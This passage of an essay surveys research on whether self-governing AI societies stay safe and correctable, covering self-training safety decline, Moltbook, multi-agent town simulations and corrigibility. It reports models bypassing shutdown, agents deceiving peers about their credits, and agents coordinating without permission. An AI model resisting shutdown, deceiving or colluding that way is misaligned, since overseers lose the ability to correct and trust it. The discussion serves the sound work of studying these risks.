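The archive also can't contain wishes that people form after the founders seal it. If people learned to record their dreams a century later, an isolated society could only guess whether they wanted machines to watch the recordings. The inequality is a limit here because, without contact, the society can't learn anything about people that its founders' records don't already imply. But a society that looked after people could ask them, so complete isolation is a much more realistic assumption for a colony a thousand light years away than for machines living among their creators.

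*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes agents becoming less safe along every path of self-modification it examined, but leaves open whether a loop without human input could preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next.

### Twenty rounds of self-training

The trilemma paper tested two closed systems, both with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one, a questioner agent wrote problems and a solver agent trained on them. The questioner then trained on the solver's results, and the cycle repeated. In the other, the agents learned by adding to a memory. Each round, one agent discussed a topic with all the others, and a summary went into the memory.

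Both systems ran for 20 rounds. To test safety, the researchers used an automated attack to try to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests. They recorded how often the attack worked and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). They also tested truthfulness with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance.

Both systems got worse on both tests. In the questioner-and-solver system, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The shared-memory system's resistance to attack fell more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the summaries passed on factual mistakes.

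These results are weak evidence for an impossibility theorem. The attack was already getting quite harmful answers before any self-training, with a starting score of 3.6 out of 5. The researchers also report no matching run in which people corrected the agents, so the decline could come from isolation or from further training that did nothing to maintain safety.

Other experiments suggest that such declines are common with present methods. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a model's safety can fall when it trains on its own output, even if that output contains nothing explicitly unsafe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) had agents learn only from harmless tasks, in a simulated household and on the web, and tested the household agents every 20 steps. Attacks soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs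 of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. The cross-scenario survey describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen, whose rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training.

The damage self-training does to a model's safety may be harder to repair than to cause. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that giving one model a short course of safety training after it had trained itself raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

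A better test of the trilemma would repeat the 20 rounds under two more conditions. In one, a frozen copy of the original agents would check every update, with no outside input. In the other, people would do the checking. If the frozen copy stopped the decline, isolation could not be the cause. If only people could stop it, the trilemma would be much more convincing.

### Who was writing on Moltbook

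The group also took examples from Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Some agents there announced a religion called Crustafarianism, and others said they had joined. An account named WinWard urged machines to break their shackles, and other agents praised the post. The group treated Moltbook as a closed society and interpreted these episodes as the decay its theory predicted.

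People had much more influence on Moltbook than this interpretation implies. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the forum's first two weeks. Most agents ran on software that activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li took irregular posting as a sign that a person had intervened. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent whose gaps averaged four hours with a standard deviation of one hour would score 0.25, which Li counted as autonomous. Li treated scores above 1 as suggesting human influence.

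Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The earliest post about Crustafarianism came from an agent with irregular timing. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so Li concluded that one person controlled all four.

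Timing is an imperfect guide because a person can schedule spam to appear regularly, and an unreliable server can make an autonomous agent look irregular. Li also tried to confirm the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. The account is inconsistent, with human-influenced agents returning first in one passage and autonomous agents resuming before people did in another.

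Even an agent that posts on schedule may be following a person's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules, and concludes that the agents were "not fully autonomous". By contrast, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) states that most agents ran on their own schedules and only some received occasional human guidance. But that study discarded 58% of its collected posts as automated spam.

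Moltbook therefore can't show what happens to an isolated society. It was also barely a society, since its agents rarely held conversations. According to Li, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned one another's comments only about 1% of the time.

### Agents that make their own rules

Controlled experiments provide better evidence about whether agents can govern themselves. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes the simplest. It paired agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. They could remember their last five games, but nobody told them that they belonged to a group. With three of the four language models tested, the whole group had settled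 on one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Most of these conventions lasted once they had formed, but they could be overturned if enough agents always used a different letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. With one model, the group abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

Ashery and colleagues also found that a group could consistently favour one letter even though its members showed no preference when tested alone. Testing agents one at a time could miss this, so the loyalty tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose would have to cover groups as well as individual machines. The experiment used language models that are now old, and choosing letters involves no conflict of interest.

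Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round to stay in the game. The fish left after each catch doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. Agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight language models, running the game five times with each.

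When the lake could hold 100 fish, the agents could catch 50 a round indefinitely, and they needed only 35. Nobody starved in 21 of the 40 groups without laws, compared with 30 of the 40 with laws, though the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the capacity fell to 56, so the lake could support a catch of only 28 a round, enough for four of the five agents. No group without laws avoided starvation, and only one of the 40 with laws did.

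The agents often proposed the solution and then voted it down. Bills that would expel an identifiable member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those bills passed. In a separate test, Rehm had voters consider different versions of another expulsion law. It got 8% approval when the preview named the agent who would be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. When the agents had a reserve of 100 units that they could distribute by law, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, ten of them without losing a member.

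This sensitivity to presentation matters for a society that plans to live by a permanent constitution, because decisions could change with the wording of each ballot even if the constitution's text stayed the same. In one of Rehm's tests, a one-sentence change in framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. That supports Finnveden and colleagues' concern that briefings could bias the rulings of fresh copies.

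The fishery results also fit earlier findings. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews experiments in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a shared resource, and notes that stronger reasoning does not reliably make agents cooperate.

### Five towns for fifteen days

The experiment that most resembles a small civilisation is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which set up five copies of a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each town had ten agents and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. With 70% approval, they could also change the rules, share out resources or create new agents. Four towns each used a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture.

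| Language model | Agents alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after collapse within four days | Rapid and extreme | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rising throughout | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | 0 | 0 |
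| All four mixed | 3 | 237 acts | 12 | 15 |

The Claude town looks best on most measures, but it had the most confirmed deceptions. Agents there told others they had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the town's accounts showed they still had some. Of the 332 votes they cast, 98% were in favour. Such agreement could be a weakness in a society that relied on its members to catch one another's mistakes.

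None of the towns did much to reproduce or improve itself. Agents in the mixed town approved a plan for a new member called Lux, and two of them published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Across all five towns, agents added only two tools, which they used nine times in total. People supplied the computers, electricity and language models throughout.

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's safety depends partly on the other agents around it. The clearest evidence is that forbidden acts made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The evidence that badly behaved agents make well-behaved ones worse is much weaker. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three forbidden acts out of 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude town.

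The published numbers come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and report broadly similar outcomes, but they make no statistical claim about which model is best. They used cheaper models rather than each company's strongest. The agents could also read live news and use the internet, so even these towns were not isolated. It is unclear how long the towns ran, because the study describes the 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another.

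### How long agents can work alone

Outside such simulations, people still choose the goals, check the results and step in when agents get stuck. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures how much work AI systems can do without this help. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

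Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data as of 6 October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours. For an 80% chance of success, the horizon was only about 70 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't measure every new model. These figures may therefore understate what the newest systems can do.

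If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days from 12 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after roughly 2.6 years. Agents would still fail at half the tasks of that length, and a society that ran its own power stations would need a much higher success rate or reliable ways to recover from failures.

The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 offer some hope about longer tasks. If the system had a constant risk of failure per minute, an 80% chance of success at 70 minutes would mean only about a 10% chance at 12 hours, but METR's estimate is 50%. Agents may be correcting some of their own mistakes, or the longer tasks may be hard in ways that have little to do with their length. Either way, forecasts that compound the failure risk of short tasks can be too pessimistic.

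AI systems may also help to repair their own faults. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, though this is a company's account of its own technology. Regular repairs could keep damage from building up, as they could in self-copying probes, but somebody has to recognise a failure first, and a society whose members had all drifted in the same direction might not notice one.

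More autonomy also gives agents more room to act together against their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated with one another without permission.

### From fifteen days to a million years

Short experiments are most informative when something goes wrong quickly. The Grok town collapsed within four days, which was long enough to reject a design like it. Akkil and colleagues found that differences between their towns were visible within the first week, so brief trials may be a good way to eliminate bad designs.

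Surviving for 15 days is very weak evidence that an AI society would last. If the risk of collapse is the same every day, one town that survives that long shows, with 95% confidence, only that the daily risk is below about 18%. If a thousand towns all survived for 15 days, the limit would fall to about 7% a year. To show with the same confidence that a society has at least even odds of lasting a million years, researchers would need about 4.3 million years of operation without a collapse, or around 105 million towns that each survived for 15 days.

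Even that many towns would reveal nothing about dangers that appear only with age, because none would run for as long as 16 days. A slow change in goals, or a flaw that mattered only after the machines had redesigned themselves a thousand times, could go undetected in every trial.

Researchers can partly get round this by counting training rounds instead of days. If goals change mainly when machines retrain or redesign themselves, a laboratory might compress thousands of years of slow redesign into a few months. The trilemma experiment's twenty rounds are far too few for that. At the rate seen in those rounds, the harmfulness score would reach its maximum of 5 after another 36, and the test could no longer detect any further worsening.

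The experiments also leave out most of the safeguards that a carefully designed society would have. None reset its workers every evening, had fresh copies review important decisions, or gave an untouched copy of the original agents the power to reject changes. The declines are good evidence that present systems don't stay safe on their own. Nobody has yet tested, even for a few thousand rounds, whether safety could survive in a society built to protect it.

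## Whether anyone could still correct the system

No known method guarantees that a machine society will keep good goals, so its founders might want to leave somebody able to change it. If nobody could, the society would keep every mistake its founders made. But anyone with the power to improve the society could also make it worse, so a faction might capture that power and use it to rule.

Even very thoughtful founders would make serious mistakes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill discusses Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally committed but defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. Suppose Aristotle had founded a machine government with permanent laws. Machines would eventually have done all the work, so his reason for slavery would have disappeared. If the laws had included slavery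 but not his reason for it, the government would still be enforcing it today, and a government that lasted a million years would run for more than 400 times as long as the period since his death. A stored copy of his mind might notice that the reason no longer applied, but it might also find a new reason to keep slavery, because it would still hold his other beliefs about who deserved to be free.

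### The case for openness

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, and wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill quotes the letter in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and proposes something similar for the period around the arrival of AGI. Major new laws and institutions would lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years or the time it takes the machines to do a certain amount of computing, unless people renewed them.

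Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that.

Societies have also changed their values because old people die and younger ones think differently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on this, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. Rulers who never aged would weaken this source of change. They could weaken it further by designing new citizens, human or digital, who approved of the government. People might even edit their own minds, for example to make their religious faith immune to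 evidence. A society could therefore lose the ability to correct itself even if no law prevented correction.

Ord and MacAskill want humanity to go through a "long reflection" before making choices it can't undo. People would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then work out what is valuable before settling the stars. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists suggested lengths ranging from "centuries (or more)" (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill). MacAskill thinks the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, so a million years would be at most 0.2% of that time. AI systems would supply arguments, but people would make the moral judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless just to tell the machines to work out what is right and do it.

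*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether people could make themselves safe without first making irreversible choices, such as settling space. Preventing such choices throughout the reflection would also be difficult. A probe like the one Freitas designed could cross the galaxy in a little over 800,000 years, so one launched at the start of a million-year reflection could reach the far side before the reflection ended. Preventing every such launch would require a power much like a dominant institution, and that power would have to yield once people had decided what to do.

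Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, raises a different objection, that a plan to reflect later does nothing to stop things going wrong before careful people who are willing to change their minds are in charge. He is more worried about that period because if such people control the future, they have already avoided most of the bad outcomes.

### The case for permanence

Under Jefferson's rule, a constitution would need about 52,600 renewals in a million years. If each renewal gave some faction a one-in-10,000 chance of seizing power and abolishing all future renewals, the constitution would have about a 0.5% chance of getting through them all. A society that is free to close itself to change will probably do so eventually. Keeping it open may therefore require at least one permanent rule, against abolishing the process for changing the other rules.

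*AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that some stability may be necessary to stop people from locking in bad values. Founders might also want to make basic human rights permanent, because a right that any majority can suspend gives a minority little protection. They could permanently ban weapons powerful enough to end civilisation in a single use.

Permanence can also help rivals cooperate. MacAskill describes two countries that give their military and police AI systems the goal of enforcing a treaty. If each country can inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm that they have this goal, neither has to trust the other's future leaders. The treaty need not last for ever, but it would not reassure either country if the other could change it alone.

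Even a good permanent rule can have harmful gaps. If founders banned the ownership of people but counted only biological humans as people, the rule would still allow digital people to be owned. Closing that gap would require amending a rule that was meant to be unamendable.

### Leaving a few ways to change it

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a compromise in which an institution can change only through a few routes that it endorses, such as votes or moral reflection. MacAskill describes an AGI that would enforce a constitution. Stored copies of the original AGI would be used to check that its successors were still loyal. He compares restarting one of these copies to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

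If the constitution included an amendment procedure, the machines would follow it as faithfully as the rest of the document. They would carry out a valid amendment even if the founders would have strongly opposed it. For example, machines loyal to a constitution written by Madison would still enforce Jefferson's 19-year limit on constitutions, which Madison argued against, if the voters chose it.

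But the procedure might be a poor one. MacAskill points out that in most democracies each voter names one candidate, although researchers have known of much better methods for decades. New methods shift power from one group to another, so they rarely replace old ones. If the founders chose a bad voting method, it could stay in place for a million years.

They would also have to decide who votes. Equal votes for digital beings would bring back the problem of voters who copy themselves, but without a vote digital beings would have no say in the laws that governed them.

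Even a fair vote depends on what the voters know, and in a machine civilisation the machines would supply nearly all their information. Suppose 10,000 people vote on an amendment, and each has a 51% chance of judging it correctly. If they judge independently, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 51% of the time. Shared information removes the benefit of having many voters, just as a shared fault removes the benefit of having many copies. A dishonest adviser could make the majority's judgement even less reliable without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention.

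MacAskill, who thinks people are more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much, suggests that an independent agency could rate AI models by how well they help users form accurate beliefs. But an agency that rated superintelligent advisers would need very capable machines. The best protection might be several groups of machines with different designers and training, each with something to gain from exposing the others' mistakes. People could also check a random sample of claims, for example by visiting a hospital to see whether it was treating patients. This would catch careless machines, but a clever, dishonest one might lie only about things people couldn't check.

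Voters also need to be able to refuse. If the machines' authority expired every 20 years but people could not grow food or run power stations without them, people would renew it every time. Voters could realistically refuse only if another group of machines, or people who had kept the necessary skills, were ready to take over.

### Building machines that accept correction

An amendment has no effect if the machines refuse to obey it, and an agent with fixed goals has a reason to refuse, as Omohundro argued. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an AI that has only partly learned its intended goal may also have a reason to resist learning the rest during training.

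Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015:

- The agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
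- It preserves their ability to correct it as it evolves.

A self-improving civilisation would find the last condition especially difficult, because every redesign would have to satisfy it.

One way to keep a machine correctable is to make it unsure of what people want. Suppose it assigns a project a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead without asking, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it lets people stop the project when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the machine has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

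That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain. If it is 99.9% sure the project is good, and people wrongly stop 5% of good projects, going ahead is worth about 9.97 on average, compared with 9.49 for leaving the decision to people. After studying people for a million years, machines might be this certain about nearly everything, including things they were wrong about.

Thorstad replies that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence, because people seldom make one without a reason. A machine that cares about human wishes would also dislike ignoring the request. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. This is a good reply for emergencies, and Thorstad limits his argument to requests that would prevent an existential catastrophe, but it helps less with a long-standing moral mistake. Aristotle's machines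 would not see slavery as an emergency, and they might conclude that the people who wanted to end it were confused.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept working 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. Clear instructions evidently matter a great deal, but the experiment is weak evidence of how machines with a society to protect would behave.

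The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, an agent that prefers staying on to being off will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and one that prefers being off will try to press it. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad thinks an agent that respected human wishes would care about the tampering itself, at least once someone had asked it to shut down.

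Another approach is to build agents with no preference between longer and shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in 2026 on small grids where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose long and short games about equally often, and in each they collected nearly as many coins as the time allowed.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality can waste a great deal. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a thousand, a neutral agent will choose the short game half the time and average about 500 coins. Neutral agents would also be a strange choice for a civilisation meant to last, because they would have no reason to prefer repairing their power supply to letting it fail, unless their designers could make them neutral only about shutdowns that people ordered.

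Hudson claims that a method can make nearly any goal corrigible without a loss of performance. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward in an imagined situation where it could block changes to its goals without giving up any reward. Since it can already block changes in that situation, the agent gains nothing by working to block them in reality. The method produced corrigible behaviour in grid-world tests and in language models whose instructions included it. It also discourages agents from deliberately modifying themselves, so a society that used it would need someone outside to order each redesign.

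*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that its agents are corrigible in a single round of a game with an off switch. For agents that create other agents, it proves only that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays below a limit that depends on how accurately they learn and plan. This second result gives later events less weight. At a discount of 1% a year, an event a thousand years away counts for about 0.004% as much as one today, so the guarantee is of little use to a society that plans to last a million years.

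A corrigible superintelligence would also have to accept limits that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three ways this might happen. The system might sincerely value accepting correction, but giving it that value is itself the alignment problem. Its designers might build barriers that no amount of intelligence could defeat, but nobody has shown how. The system might also decide that keeping people's trust was useful, but that reason weakens once the machines no longer need people, as does Moravec's hope that reputation would keep them decent.

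### The containment proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would be dangerous. Designers who can't be sure that machines will accept correction therefore can't fall back on a check that is always right.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to predict whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve it. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted.

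The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and does something harmful if T ever stops.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.
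5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, with input as complicated as the state of the world. They accept that people could still use approximate checks, which would sometimes be wrong.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to check. Similarly, anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers already prove important facts about particular programs, including an operating system. They could also design an AI that never runs arbitrary programs, even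 one more capable than people at every task people routinely do.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such systems. Designers would start with a few parts proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve that safety. They could also add a judge that checks every output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. They could not instead test every possible input, because even a 300-bit input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

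The judge needs a definition of a bad output, which is as hard as defining benevolence. It also can't examine an output until the AI finishes, so Melo and colleagues want AI systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. They warn that running such a system in a loop, as AI agents do, can remove that guarantee. A civilisation that runs indefinitely is such a loop, so its designers would have to prove both that each step is safe and that no sequence of safe steps could add up to something harmful.

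Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that even if people could certify a system as safe today, no general procedure could determine whether it would still be safe after it next modified itself. Using a second AGI as a supervisor does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to certify the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

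The limit CSER identified applies here too. A society doesn't have to allow arbitrary changes. It could accept only redesigns that came with a proof of safety, which a much simpler machine could check. Nobody would be able to prove some good redesigns safe, so the society would have to reject them and would improve more slowly. People would still have to state correctly what they wanted the machines to prove.

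### If the machines matter too

Many of these safeguards would be wrong if the machines had experiences and interests of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting AI workers often, starting copies to judge difficult cases, testing systems in simulated emergencies and reading their thoughts. Few people would think it acceptable to treat human workers this way.

How bad the resets would be depends on what they do to a mind. If a million workers went back to an earlier version every evening, there would be 365 million resets a year. This might be a serious but bearable loss if a reset is like forgetting a day, but if it ends one mind and starts another, the institution would be ending that many lives a year. Switching off copies made for a single decision raises the same problem. A realistic loyalty test might also terrify a system that believed the situation was real.

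The machines might never complain. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to argue for their own rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. Designers could also make machines that enjoy being reset, but this would be uncomfortably like a dictator designing citizens who approve of the dictatorship.

MacAskill thinks giving AI too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control. If machines had a right to refuse any reset or redesign, for example, people couldn't correct a machine that objected. But good treatment and fair pay could give machines less reason to rebel.

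Some safeguards could be gentler. An institution could store a worker's memories instead of erasing them, and use realistic loyalty tests only when nothing else would work. It could also give routine jobs to simple tools that are unlikely to have experiences, though nobody can yet reliably tell which systems do.

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a permanent mistake about their rights could affect nearly everyone who ever lives. If the founders ruled that people may own any machine, they might repeat Aristotle's mistake of defending slavery, on a far larger scale. Giving every machine an equal vote for ever would quickly make people a tiny minority, unable to reverse the decision. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said of a society where people and advanced AI live together ethically, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." He therefore wants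 any early law on AI rights to expire, so that people who know more can decide again.
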